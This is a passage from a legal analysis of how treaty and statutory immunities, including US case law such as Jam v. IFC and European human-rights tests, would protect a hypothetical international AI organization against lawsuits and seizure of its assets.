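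INTERPOL responded with a General Agreement that any member country can join. It presented the agreement to its General Assembly in Marrakech in November 2025 and then opened it for signature. The agreement covers legal process, travel, communications and money, and has a modern definition of archives intended to protect the information that police forces share. Katzenberg and Kuthiala, who work for INTERPOL, describe its protections as uniform across the membership, but the agreement applies only in countries that join.

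CERN's 2004 protocol similarly extended the organization's protection to member states beyond its two hosts. An AI organization would do better to put the common rules in its charter, so that no state could join without accepting them. It would still need a separate host-state agreement for each large site, to cover the site's buildings, power lines and guards.

### The EU alternative

The European Union can protect a body in all its member states at once by creating it as a Joint Undertaking, a public body under EU law that often has companies or research associations as partners. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for supercomputers, owns or partly owns machines that national computing centres house and operate. Its founding regulation applies Protocol No 7, the EU treaty protocol on privileges and immunities, to EuroHPC and its staff.

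The protocol makes the EU's premises and archives inviolable. National authorities may not seize EU property or impose other measures of constraint on it without permission from the EU's Court of Justice. When deciding whether to give permission, the Court considers whether the measure would interfere with the EU's functioning and independence, so a creditor has some chance of collecting.

Protocol No 7 does not give the EU general immunity from suit. EU courts hear claims that the treaties reserve for them, including most claims for harm outside a contract, and national courts can hear others. A family suing an AI Joint Undertaking for wrongful death might therefore have to use the EU courts in Luxembourg instead of a local court, but it would be better placed than if it were suing a conventional international organization, whose immunity could leave it without any court.

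The protocol's disadvantages are mostly geographical. It binds only EU member states, so it does not protect chips in Virginia or an office in Geneva. Even within the EU, the building that houses a EuroHPC machine usually belongs to the national centre, which does not gain immunity by hosting the machine. The Joint Undertaking that Petropoulos and colleagues proposed for a European AI laboratory would suit a project that stayed in Europe, but it would not be enough for an organization with the example body's 12 members, which include the United States.

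### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The newest treaty body for AI is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The agreement makes it an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai.

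Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the agreement. Three days later, Cao and Sun (2026), also writing for Xinhua, quoted the foreign ministry as saying that China was the first to ratify and that the organization had 38 founding members. The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force.

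The organization's immunities are not clear from the available accounts. An article-by-article analysis by Magliveras, a professor of international law, covers its functions, voting, finances and membership but does not mention immunities. They may be set out in the founding agreement or in a separate headquarters agreement with China. Until the terms are clear, it would be unsafe to assume that property sent to Shanghai would be immune there.

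The organization's listed functions are cooperation on training and standards, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support for open-source development. The list does not specifically include holding frontier models. But the organization may accept contributions from companies and earn revenue from joint projects, so it could come to own some AI assets.

The low threshold for entry into force matters to the organization's independence. Magliveras points out that the organization could start work with three members, and that two would then make a quorum. If China, the host, were one of the three, it would make up a third of the membership. Immunity would offer little protection against a host that could dominate the organization's decisions, including whether to waive that immunity.

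### What the host still controls

Even a well-drafted agreement leaves the host in physical control of the surroundings. The host's police guard the road, its border officers decide who reaches the site, and a utility subject to its law supplies the power. Raab-Gray and Marelli similarly observe that states can store and protect data on their own territory, while organizations have none and must depend partly on their hosts.

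Host arrangements can break down, as UNRWA's recently did in East Jerusalem. Israel agreed in 1967 to facilitate the agency's work, but it ended that arrangement in November 2024, after its parliament passed laws against the agency's operations. The UN immunities convention, which Israel joined in 1949, still applied. On 22 October 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that Israel must respect the inviolability of UN premises, including UNRWA's, and the immunity of UN property from interference. The Court's advisory opinions carry great legal authority, but it cannot enforce them.

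On 8 December 2025 Israeli police and municipal officials entered UNRWA's East Jerusalem compound, which its staff had left in January. The city said it was collecting unpaid property tax. UNRWA denied owing any, since the UN is exempt. Philippe Lazzarini, then the head of UNRWA, said the officials cut communications and seized furniture and computer equipment. Later that month Israel's parliament passed a law to cut off electricity and water to the agency's facilities, and in January 2026 Israeli crews began demolishing buildings in the compound.

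This was an extreme case, in disputed territory and after an open break between the agency and the government. A quarrel between Switzerland and the example body would be very unlikely to end in demolition. But a government that wanted an AI data centre to stop work could use much milder measures, such as delaying visas for engineers or repairs to a power line, and the organization might struggle to prove that the delay was deliberate.

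A long notice period would give the organization time to move if the host decided to end the agreement but still honored its terms. Estonia's agreement requires 24 months' notice. The ICRC's requires only six, which would be very little time to find a new site and power supply for tens of thousands of chips. The forest institute's agreement has no clause letting the UK leave on notice. If the host broke the agreement, the organization would need a copy of its weights in another country, as Estonia has for its government data. The copy would preserve the model, but the organization would still lose the chips it needed to run it.

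## When a lawsuit against the organization can proceed in a US court

The agreement with Switzerland would not help the example body much if its electricity supplier or the bereaved family sued in the United States, where the body would normally have only the restrictive immunity that the Immunities Act provides. Under that immunity, US courts can hear some claims against an organization but must dismiss others, and the parties may argue for years about which kind theirs is.

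### The Gujarat power plant case

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), based in Washington, is the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies in developing countries. It had 184 member states when its case reached the Supreme Court. In 2008 it lent $450 million to an Indian company, Coastal Gujarat Power Limited, to help build a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat. The loan agreement required the company to follow an environmental and social plan, and the IFC could withdraw its support if the company did not. An internal IFC audit later found that the company had not complied and that the IFC had supervised the project inadequately.

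Farmers and fishermen living near the plant and a local village sued the IFC in Washington in 2015. They alleged that coal dust, ash and water from the cooling system had ruined much of the surrounding air, land and water. Two courts held that the IFC was immune, following a 1998 decision that gave international organizations the virtually absolute immunity foreign governments had in 1945, when Congress passed the Immunities Act.

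Foreign governments had much less immunity by 2015 than in 1945. The State Department stopped supporting immunity for their commercial acts in 1952, and Congress wrote the narrower rule into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act in 1976. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives organizations "the same immunity" as foreign governments, and in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) the Supreme Court had to decide whether this meant the immunity governments had in 1945 or the immunity they have today. The Court ruled seven to one that it meant today's immunity, with one justice not taking part.

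In the opinion published by FindLaw, Chief Justice Roberts relied mainly on the wording of the Immunities Act. He compared it to the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gives all citizens the "same right" to make contracts as white citizens and which courts read as a continuing guarantee of equality. Where Congress wanted a fixed level of protection in the Immunities Act, it specified one, as in the provision that makes an organization's property "immune from search". Roberts also applied a rule of interpretation, well established by 1945, under which a statute that refers to a whole body of law includes later changes to that law, while a statute that cites another by its title adopts it as it then stood. The State Department had read the Immunities Act this way since the 1970s.

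The IFC objected that organizations and governments have immunity for different reasons. It argued that if a member's courts could judge an organization, that member could second-guess the decisions of all the others, and that development banks were especially exposed because they do their work through loans. Roberts thought these concerns were "inflated". He wrote that the Act supplies only a default rule and that a charter can always set a different level of immunity, as those of the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) do. The IFC's charter does not provide for absolute immunity. Plaintiffs would also have to show that their claims are connected to the United States.

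Even if all 12 members of the example body agreed in its charter to absolute immunity, the body could still have only restrictive immunity in Virginia unless the charter clause was self-executing or Congress had enacted it.

### Justice Breyer's dissent

Justice Breyer thought the wording could not settle the question, because "as is enjoyed" does not specify a time, so he looked at Congress's purpose in 1945. The United States was helping to found several organizations whose agreements promised them broad immunity, and Congress passed the Act to honor those promises. Until the United States joined the UN immunities convention in 1970, even the UN depended on the Act for its immunity from commercial suits in American courts.

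Breyer added that these organizations needed commercial immunity more than most governments did, because they carried out their missions by buying and shipping goods. The UN Relief and Rehabilitation Administration sent billions of pounds of food, clothing and other supplies to people freed from Nazi rule. The United States required it to spend the equivalent of 67% of its budget on American goods and services. It is hard to believe that the same Congress meant to let the agency's immunity from suits over those purchases disappear whenever the immunity rules for governments changed.

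Breyer's dissent is most persuasive on who can correct a mistake. Under the Act, a president may withhold, withdraw or limit an organization's immunity but may not enlarge it. If organizations started with absolute immunity, a president could remove it from one that behaved like an ordinary business. But if they start with restrictive immunity, only a new statute or a suitable treaty can give them more, however much harm a lawsuit might do. An AI laboratory would illustrate his concern. It would buy chips and power on a huge scale, and a Virginia jury's opinion of its safety testing might in practice become the standard for all 12 members.

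The best answer to his history came nine years before *Jam*, in *OSS Nokalva, Inc. v. European Space Agency* (2010), decided by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and nearby states. The court counted 80 designated organizations, 39 of them designated by presidents after 1976. Those 39 received "the same immunity" as governments when governments no longer had absolute immunity. The court also saw no compelling reason to give states more immunity when they act through an organization than when they act alone, and it worried that they might otherwise use organizations to escape their legal obligations. Both points apply well to a new AI body. Its founders would know what the Act offered before they joined, and several of them might be tempted to do jointly what any of them could be sued for doing alone.

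### How a judge decides whether an exception applies

Under the U.S. Code, a foreign state is immune unless one of the listed exceptions applies, and since *Jam* the same rule has applied to international organizations. The plaintiff must first present facts that fit an exception. The organization must then prove that the exception does not apply, so the exception applies if the evidence is evenly balanced. The exceptions most relevant to an AI body cover commercial activity, waiver and some injuries in the United States. Another exception covers expropriated property.

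The commercial exception can apply in three ways. The claim may be based on:

- a commercial activity that the organization carries on in the United States;
- an act in the United States connected with its commercial activity elsewhere; or
- an act abroad, connected with commercial activity abroad, that has a direct effect in the United States.

Judges therefore ask whether private parties engage in this type of activity, whether the activity has a sufficient link with the United States, and whether it is the core of the plaintiff's claim. Plaintiffs who easily meet the first two requirements often lose on the third.

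### Whether AI work is commercial

Congress told judges to decide whether an activity is commercial by looking at its nature, not its purpose. In the Supreme Court's standard example, a government that buys army boots, or even bullets, acts commercially because companies buy goods too, even though the government's purpose is national defense. A government that restricts currency exchange is immune because no company can impose such a restriction.

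A public mission does little to protect a defendant from suit, as the Second Circuit's *Pablo Star Ltd. v. Welsh Gov't* (2020) shows. A company that claimed the copyright in a photograph of the poet Dylan Thomas sued the Welsh Government for using it on its website and in a brochure for a walking tour of Greenwich Village. The Welsh Government replied that it had a statutory duty to promote Wales and was not trying to make a profit. The court held that it had acted commercially, because airlines and travel agents publish the same kind of advertising. In 2006 another appeals court took a similar view of Australia's national science agency, which had obtained a US patent on wireless networking and tried to license it. According to Crowell & Moring's *Foreign Patentee's Licensing Efforts Satisfy "Commercial Activity" Exception To Federal Sovereign Immunities* (2006), the court reasoned that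 private entities also obtain and license patents.

But courts sometimes give more weight to the context of an act. In 2020 the Second Circuit also held Greece immune in a dispute over an ancient figurine. The court considered Greece's ownership claim thoroughly sovereign because it depended on laws that nationalize antiquities, even though private collectors also make ownership claims, according to HHR Art Law's *Second Circuit Holds That FSIA Bars Suit Against Sovereign Asserting Cultural Patrimony* (2020).

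A 2022 decision by the Fourth Circuit matters more to the example body, because that court's territory includes Virginia. The court held that South Korea had not acted commercially when it bought F-35 fighter jets and a military satellite through a tightly regulated US government program that is not open to private buyers. The ruling departed from earlier cases, as the title of Freshfields' *Fourth Circuit Breaks with Existing Authority* suggests, and is not easy to reconcile with the example of the bullets.

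Selling access to a model is almost certainly commercial, since dozens of companies do it. That would be true even if the example body charged only enough to cover its costs.

Giving access away is a closer question, though a body that offered a free chatbot to the public would probably lose. AI companies do that too, and the Welsh Government lost in *Pablo Star* even though it had no profit motive. The body would have a better case if it supplied a model to the health ministries of poorer members under agreements between governments, because that looks more like foreign aid. It could also cite an older case about the Tokyo city government, in which the Second Circuit distinguished between promoting other people's commerce and engaging in commerce. But the court in *Pablo Star* limited that case's usefulness by pointing out that the plaintiff was an employee suing over harassment, not over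 the promotional work.

Both sides have reasonable arguments about whether training a model is commercial. A plaintiff would point out that companies train models in the same way, by buying chips and data and running computations, and that a public purpose is irrelevant. The organization would reply that training involves no customer. A laboratory that trained a model only to study it would look more like a public science institute than a business. Even if a judge agreed with the organization, suppliers could still sue over the purchases for the training, because buying chips is commercial whatever the buyer does with them.

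The organization's argument would be much stronger if its members banned private companies from training advanced models, as the MAGIC proposal recommends. Only the organization could then lawfully train them, and the Fourth Circuit's reasoning about fighter jets might make that training a sovereign activity. If so, the members would have increased their organization's immunity by outlawing its competitors. A judge could avoid this odd result by asking what type of activity training is, regardless of who is currently allowed to do it. That seems closer to the Supreme Court's approach, but a judge in Virginia would have to explain why the fighter-jet decision did not apply.

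### The link with the United States

An activity "carried on in the United States" must have substantial contact with the country. Congress did not define "substantial contact", but courts require more than the minimum contacts needed to sue an ordinary foreign company in a US court. The Welsh Government's campaign met this test because the government had hired New York companies to print material, worked with a local tour operator and sent the photographs to American media companies. Its argument that it had planned the campaign in Wales and kept its servers in the United Kingdom did not change the result.

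The example body could hardly deny substantial contact with the United States while it ran 60,000 chips in Virginia for paying customers. If it kept all its machines in Geneva, the answer would depend on how actively it sought American business. An advertising campaign or a contract with a US reseller would count for much more than a website that Americans happened to find.

### Finding the core of the claim

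The Supreme Court explained this requirement in a 2015 case about a railway accident. Carol Sachs bought a Eurail pass from a travel agent in the United States and was later injured at a station in Austria. She argued that the sale was commercial activity in the United States and that the railway should have warned her about the danger. She lost because the sale itself was not wrongful and any wrongdoing had happened in Austria.

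The Gujarat plaintiffs lost for the same reason when their case returned to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. They argued that the IFC had approved the payments and neglected its supervision at its headquarters there. But the court held in *Budha Ismail Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2021) that the core of the case was how the plant had been built and run, because that was what injured the plaintiffs. It made no difference that another company ran the plant or that the plant might never have existed without the loan. One judge added that general allegations of decisions at headquarters were not enough. The plaintiffs did not rely on the part of the exception about direct effects in the United States, which would not have covered injuries in India anyway. In April 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v.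 International Finance Corporation* (2022).

After the trial court applied the new standard in 2020 and again ruled against the plaintiffs, EJIL: Talk!'s *Jam v IFC before the D.C. District Court* predicted that almost no lawsuits against organizations would follow. This was a little too pessimistic. In *Ramona Matos Rodriguez v. Pan American Health Organization* (2022), the D.C. Circuit allowed a claim to proceed even though the forced labor behind it had allegedly taken place in Brazil.

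The Cuban physicians alleged that Brazil paid for their work through the organization's bank account in Washington. They said the organization sent 85% of the money to Cuba and 10% to them, and kept 5%. The organization argued that moving money is harmless by itself, so the core of the case must be the alleged forced labor in Brazil. The judges disagreed because a US statute makes it unlawful to benefit knowingly from a venture that uses forced labor. If the physicians were right, the organization had broken that law in Washington.

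The judges also examined each claim separately. The trial judge had already upheld the organization's immunity against the claims that it had itself supplied or transported forced labor, and those claims were not part of the appeal. A plaintiff with several legal theories may therefore be allowed to pursue only one of them, and Congress can bring more conduct within reach of the courts without amending the Immunities Act. If Congress banned knowingly profiting from a dangerous AI system, an organization that collected the profits in the United States would be easier to sue there.

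### When an organization has agreed to be sued

Under the Immunities Act, an organization waives its immunity only if it does so expressly, whereas a foreign government can also waive its immunity by implication. The IFC's charter provides that "actions may be brought against" it, but the federal appeals court in Washington held that this did not cover the Gujarat claims. Since 1983 the court has read such general clauses narrowly, asking whether allowing that type of lawsuit would help the organization do its work. Under this test, a borrower can usually sue a development bank, because borrowers would not trust the bank's loans otherwise, but an employee or a neighbor of a project usually cannot.

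The D.C. Circuit's *Noah J. Rosenkrantz v. Inter-American Development Bank* (2022) applied this approach to two executives and a company that the bank had barred from projects it financed. The bank had accused the executives of practices such as fraud and corruption. They said it had withheld records and prejudged the case, in breach of its own procedures. They argued plausibly that court review would encourage investment by reassuring the bank's commercial partners. But the judges weighed the costs and benefits and found that the bank had not waived its immunity, according to Justia's *Noah Rosenkrantz v. Inter-American Development Bank* (2022).

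The commercial exception did not help them either. They alleged a breach of contract, but the judges found that their complaint was really about the fairness of an internal investigation. An AI organization that cut off a customer for suspected misuse could argue the same about the customer's lawsuit. The customer would have a better chance if it sued over something specific that the contract promised, such as a refund or a notice period.

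EarthRights, which represented the Gujarat plaintiffs, told the Supreme Court that judges had invented this test. The Immunities Act allows organizations to waive immunity and does not require courts to find a waiver useful before enforcing it. This is a strong argument, especially since the Court relied so heavily on the Act's wording in *Jam*. But the Court did not take up the question, so courts in Washington still apply the test.

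*OSS Nokalva* shows the risk to suppliers of relying on an organization's general promise to waive immunity. A New Jersey company that had licensed software to the European Space Agency between 1996 and 2004 alleged that the agency had passed the software to others without permission and had not paid for all of it. Several contracts sent disputes to the New Jersey courts, but the agency claimed it had agreed to this by mistake. The agency's convention also required its governing council to waive immunity when it would impede justice, and the trial judge treated that duty as if it were a waiver. The appeals court noted that the decision to waive belonged to the council, but let the case continue because the contracts were undisputedly commercial.

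An arbitration agreement does not always allow a plaintiff to sue in court. A law firm that had won an arbitration award against the IMF thought it was too small and sued to increase it. According to Carlton Fields' *DC Circuit Concludes That IMF Did Not Waive Immunity*, the court held that the IMF had not waived its immunity by agreeing to arbitrate. The IMF has absolute immunity under its own charter, to which Congress gave legal effect. An organization whose immunity comes only from the Immunities Act would have less protection, because the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act has a separate exception for enforcing certain arbitration agreements and awards.

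### Deaths and injuries on US soil

If an activity is not commercial, a plaintiff may still use the exception for torts, which are wrongs such as negligence that cause harm. It covers claims for money when the organization or its employees, acting within the scope of their jobs, cause death, injury or property damage in the United States. The exception works best for ordinary accidents. If a cooling system at the Virginia data center exploded because a technician forgot to close a valve, an injured neighbor's lawsuit would have a good chance of proceeding.

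The tort exception to immunity is less useful for harm that a model causes, because Congress excluded claims about discretionary decisions, even bad ones. An organization would describe releasing a model as a judgment about acceptable risk, which is the sort of decision this exclusion protects. A plaintiff would look for a breach of a fixed rule, such as an engineer skipping a test that the organization required. Congress also excluded claims for libel, misrepresentation and deceit, which could be a serious obstacle for people who complain that a chatbot told them or others something false.

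A lawsuit can also fail because of where the wrong occurred. In *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017), a man in Maryland alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware and recorded his activity. The appeals court in Washington held that the entire tort must occur in the United States and dismissed his claim because the spying had begun abroad. A claim over a model that engineers in Geneva had trained badly would face the same obstacle, even if every person the model harmed was American.

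### The delay before a trial

An organization may be able to delay a trial for years by claiming immunity, even if the courts eventually reject the claim. It can first argue that it is immune even if everything in the complaint is true. If that fails, it can dispute the facts with its own evidence. It may appeal immediately if it loses either argument, because immunity is meant to spare it the trial as well as the judgment.

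After losing its first appeal, the Pan American Health Organization presented evidence that none of the program's money had entered the United States. The physicians asked for jurisdictional discovery, meaning documents and testimony about whether the court has the power to hear the case. After the two sides had negotiated over this for nearly two years, the judge ordered the organization to answer ten requests for documents and two written questions, and to make one official available for questioning. The organization appealed again.

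In *Ramona Matos Rodriguez v. Pan American Health Organization*, decided on August 14, 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused to hear the organization's immediate appeal against a discovery order. An organization cannot bring such an appeal if a court has already found that the complaint fits an exception to immunity, the organization has disputed the facts, and the discovery is about those facts. When the D.C. Circuit ruled, the case was nearly eight years old, and no court had yet decided whether the organization was immune.

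In Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit Holds Jurisdictional Discovery in FSIA Cases Not Immediately Appealable* (2026), the law professor William Dodge, who had joined a brief asking for this result, called the ruling a triumph of common sense. It removes one source of delay, though the organization can still appeal if it loses on the facts. To guard against excessive discovery requests, an organization can appeal at once if a judge orders discovery before checking that the complaint fits an exception to immunity, and it can ask a higher court to stop an especially bad order.

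If the example body disputes facts such as where a model was running on a particular day, it should expect questions about them. Subject to any protection for its archives, it might have to produce server records and make an engineer available to answer them, even if the court later found it immune.

### The electricity supplier's claim

The supplier with the unpaid $40 million bill is in a good position to sue and would not need a waiver. Companies buy electricity every day, the supplier delivered this electricity in Virginia, and the core of the claim is that the example body did not pay for it. Even a judge who accepted that training frontier models is a sovereign activity should treat buying the power as commercial, like buying the army boots. The body's only promising argument would be that it bought the power through an arrangement open only to governments, as with the fighter jets,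 but an ordinary utility contract is not such an arrangement.

If a self-executing treaty gave the body absolute immunity, the commercial exception would not apply and the supplier would need a waiver. The supplier should ask for a waiver in the contract that names the courts and also covers seizure of property, because US law treats waivers of immunity from suit and from seizure separately for governments too, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit Rejects FSIA Waiver Exception to Uphold Immunity of Sovereign-Owned Property*.

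The same distinction matters when a supplier that has won under the commercial exception tries to collect. The Immunities Act covers "every form of judicial process" as well as suits, so after *Jam* the rules on seizing a foreign government's property probably apply to organizations too. The supplier must show that the property is used for a commercial activity, generally the one the claim is about. If the claim were for unpaid electricity, the supplier would have a much better chance of seizing chips that used the electricity to serve paying customers than chips reserved for safety research. The law fully protects some military property from seizure.

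### The family's claim

The family's claim is harder to predict, because training, hosting and use may all have happened in different places. Suppose the user paid for access at home in Ohio, engineers trained the model in Geneva, and chips in Virginia produced its answers. The sale was commercial and the link with the United States is clear, so the parties would argue about which conduct is the core of the claim.

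The example body would argue that the family's complaint is really about bad training and testing, which took place in Switzerland. It could cite the 2022 *Rodriguez* decision, in which the judges gave more weight to where the wrongful conduct occurred than to where people suffered. It would add that selling a subscription, like selling a railway pass, is harmless by itself.

The family would reply that in both the railway case and the Gujarat case, the dangerous conditions and the injuries were abroad, whereas here the user received the harmful answers and died in the United States. Training alone hurt nobody, just as the IFC's loan hurt nobody until the plant was running. In the railway case, the Supreme Court also quoted Justice Holmes's remark that the essentials of an injury case are found where "the boy got his fingers pinched". The family seems to have the better argument, particularly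 if it sues over the decision to keep offering the model to Americans after warnings.

If a judge nevertheless placed the core of the suit in Geneva, the family could rely on the part of the exception that covers acts abroad with a direct effect in the United States. The body would then argue that the effect was indirect because the user's own decisions came between the training and the death. The outcome may depend on the facts. The argument would be weak if the model suggested a dangerous dose of a medicine and the user took it, and stronger if the user had ignored repeated warnings.

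If the US developer trained the model before the transfer, the family could not treat that training as the example body's own commercial activity, but they could still sue over the body's decision to sell access to the model. If the body offered the model only as free assistance to governments, the family might have to rely on the tort exception, where the discretionary exclusion would be a serious problem.

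A family in Kenya would have a much weaker case against the same organization, even if the answers came from the same chips in Virginia. The family would argue that the harmful output was produced in the United States. The organization would reply that the injury happened abroad, as in the Gujarat case, and that the machine's location was almost accidental because a request may go to whichever data center has spare capacity. A US court would probably agree with the organization unless the family could identify something done in Virginia that was unlawful in itself.

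## How courts outside the United States decide

Courts outside the United States usually start from the treaty that grants the immunity. Some then ask whether the disputed act served the organization's functions, and many European courts check whether the claimant has another way to be heard. If the example body left an electricity bill unpaid at its Geneva headquarters, the supplier would probably sue there, and the Swiss judge would not begin by asking whether buying power is commercial. *Third report on the settlement of disputes* (Reinisch, 2025) surveys the rulings for the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drafts and clarifies rules of international law.

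### What the treaty covers

Many founding treaties follow the UN Charter in granting functional immunity, which is limited to what the organization's purposes require. But the agreements that fill in the details often use the UN convention's broader wording, "every form of legal process". Courts mostly read this as absolute immunity, which applies whatever the purpose of the disputed act. A court must consider that purpose if the immunity covers only official activities, as the European Forest Institute's does in the UK.

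A functional test can produce the opposite result from the US commercial test, which ignores an act's purpose. In 2007 Greece's highest administrative court held an agricultural institute in Crete immune in a dispute over a supply contract, because the contract was connected with the institute's purpose of training agricultural staff. A US court would probably have treated the contract as commercial, since companies also sign supply contracts. But functional immunity does not cover everything an organization buys. In 2004 Russia's highest commercial court refused immunity to MIR, an interstate broadcaster, over purchases of equipment and shares, which the court thought went beyond MIR's broadcasting purposes.

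An AI organization's immunity would therefore depend heavily on the functions listed in its charter. A court applying a functional test could treat paid subscriptions as official work if the list included providing access to models, but the same subscriptions would look like a sideline if the list mentioned only safety research. Member states that wrote a broad list to give their organization flexibility might not notice that they were also widening its immunity.

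Some foreign courts do use a commercial test. In 1982, Italy's highest court let a landlord sue the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization over office rent, partly because Italy had made a reservation limiting the organization's immunity to that of foreign states. In 2007, Nigeria's Supreme Court allowed a builder's claim against an African reinsurance organization because Nigerian legislation gave organizations the same immunity as states. In both cases the terms on which the country granted immunity mattered, so a claimant cannot assume that a ruling from one country will help in another.

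An organization may have no treaty protection in a country that never joined it. The International Tin Council had immunity under an agreement with the UK, where it was headquartered. When a Malaysian bank sued it in Malaysia, the High Court held in 1987 that the agreement applied only in the UK and that the council could not claim immunity for a commercial deal. The example body has 12 members, so courts in most countries would be in a similar position to Malaysia's.

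### Whether the claimant has another way to be heard

European courts often add a human-rights check, which comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Outside companies had hired two men and placed them at the European Space Agency's operations center in Darmstadt. When the work ended, the men asked the German courts to recognize them as the agency's employees. The courts dismissed the case because the agency was immune, and the men complained that Germany had denied them access to a court.

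The judges in Strasbourg accepted that protecting an organization's independence is a legitimate reason to limit that right, but said the limit must be proportionate. Whether the men had "reasonable alternative means to protect effectively their rights" was "a material factor". The judges found that they did, because they could have gone to the agency's appeals board or sued the companies that had placed them. They therefore found no violation.

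The European Convention on Human Rights binds states, and the agency was not a party to it. A claimant who uses the test in a national court therefore argues that the state would break its own obligations by granting the immunity. Switzerland and every EU member state are parties to the convention, but the United States is not.

The Belgian case *Siedler v. Western European Union* shows how demanding the test can be. The organization, a defense alliance, had an internal appeals commission for its staff, but in 2003 the Brussels Labour Court of Appeal found the commission's rules inadequate and refused immunity. The rules did not provide for public hearings or for enforcing the commission's judgments, and they did not guarantee that it would publish its decisions. The organization's own council appointed the members for only two years, which tied them too closely to the organization, and a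 claimant could not object to a particular member. Belgium's highest court upheld the decision in 2009.

In 2005, another Brussels court applied a much looser standard when a company sued the European Space Agency. It held that the company had reasonable alternatives because Belgium's representative could raise the matter with the agency or the company could complain to the agency's ombudsman, though neither could issue a binding judgment. If a diplomat's intervention is a reasonable alternative, it is hard to see why a two-year term should disqualify an appeals body. Reinisch found that national courts generally review the alternatives lightly, so *Siedler* is probably closer to the strict end than to the norm.

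Some courts have refused immunity more recently, however. In 2022 Austria's Constitutional Court held that the immunity of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, was unconstitutional because its staff had no adequate way to bring employment disputes. In January 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal rejected an immunity claim in a European Space Agency case because the claimants could not effectively challenge the agency's refusal to waive immunity. *Siedler* and the OPEC case both concerned employment, and an organization can fairly easily set up a tribunal for a known group of employees. An AI organization with millions of users would find it harder to provide a hearing for everyone its models might injure.

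### The Srebrenica case

Relatives of people murdered in the 1995 Srebrenica genocide sued the Netherlands and the United Nations in the Dutch courts. They argued that the UN could not have immunity because they had no other forum to sue it in. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2012. It doubted that *Waite and Kennedy* was meant to cover the UN, especially when the UN acted under the Security Council's powers to deal with threats to peace. Article 103 of the UN Charter also gives Charter obligations priority over those in other treaties.

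The relatives then took their case to the European Court of Human Rights and lost again. In *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica v. Netherlands* (2013), the court held that the absence of an alternative remedy does not automatically make immunity a violation. It relied on a 2012 judgment of the International Court of Justice about the immunity of states.

The example body would certainly quote that sentence, which is not limited to the UN. A claimant would reply that the case concerned a military operation under the Security Council, and that Article 103 does not give an AI organization's charter priority over human-rights treaties. The claimant seems to have the better argument, but under *Mothers of Srebrenica* the lack of another forum does not settle the case, though it weighs heavily.

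English judges have been less willing to make immunity depend on whether the claimant has an alternative remedy. In *Entico v. UNESCO* (2008), the High Court refused to impose that condition on UNESCO's immunity, partly because the treaty granting it predated the European Convention on Human Rights. That reason would not help a new AI organization, because its charter would come decades after the convention.

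### The NATO fuel contracts

A dispute over fuel for Afghanistan is a closer comparison for the electricity supplier. *Supreme Site Services and Others* (2020), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, sets out its history. Companies in the Supreme group supplied fuel for the NATO-led mission under contracts signed in 2006 and 2007 with SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Belgium. In 2013 the companies and a NATO headquarters in the Netherlands agreed to put money in a special account to cover costs remaining at the end of the contracts. A "Release of Funds" working group would decide on claims against the account.

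The companies sued for payment in a Dutch court in December 2015. In April 2016 a judge let them freeze funds in the account, at a Brussels bank, to secure a claim of about $218 million. The two sides then litigated, in separate proceedings, whether the court could hear the claim and whether the money could stay frozen.

On the first issue, the district court ruled for the companies in February 2017. *Dutch Courts Give Judgment on Immunities of NATO Supreme Headquarters*, a note by the law firm Kelley Drye, explains that the contracts had no real procedure for settling disputes, although a similar contract with another company provided for one through the International Chamber of Commerce. The court did not accept the working group, made up of people linked to the two headquarters, as a reasonable alternative. An appeal court reversed the decision and upheld immunity in December 2019. According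 to Conflict of Laws' *The SHAPE v Supreme litigation*, the companies' only remedy was that working group of NATO's own representatives.

The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in December 2021 that when a claimant has reasonable alternative means, a court can assume that immunity leaves the essence of the right to a hearing intact. The ruling confirms that this test applies to commercial contracts as well as to employment. The court said little about how independent the alternative must be, the point on which the two lower courts had disagreed. A supplier that agrees to let its customer decide their disputes cannot count on a judge to step in.

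SHAPE had a stronger legal position on the frozen money. NATO's 1952 protocol allows a headquarters to be a defendant in legal proceedings but expressly forbids seizing its property or funds, with narrow exceptions. The Rechtbank Limburg (2017), the district court that had agreed to hear the companies' claim, lifted the freeze four months later. The appeal court agreed and found no breach of the right to a fair trial.

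Belgian courts have applied the alternative-remedy test to seizures too. In *Lutchmaya v. General Secretariat of the ACP Group* (2003), a Brussels court refused immunity from execution because the organization offered no way to enforce a compensation judgment against it. Although the fuel companies' money was in Brussels, the freeze still ended because a Belgian court gave effect to the Dutch order under a 1925 treaty between the two countries.

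The Dutch Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether SHAPE's request to lift the freeze was a "civil and commercial" matter, the category covered by the EU's rules on which member state's courts may hear a case. Conflict of Laws' *CJEU on the Brussels I bis Regulation and immunity from execution* reports that the court said yes, as long as SHAPE was not exercising public powers, which the Dutch court had to assess. The EU court did not decide whether SHAPE was immune. An organization therefore cannot take a contract dispute outside the EU rules just by claiming immunity, but the claimant still has to overcome that immunity afterwards.

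### The International Law Commission's draft guidelines

The International Law Commission has been trying to reconcile immunity with access to justice. On 29 May 2026 it adopted on first reading draft guidelines on disputes involving international organizations, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026). Under the Commission's usual procedure, governments and organizations can now comment before a second reading. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, but judges may cite them.

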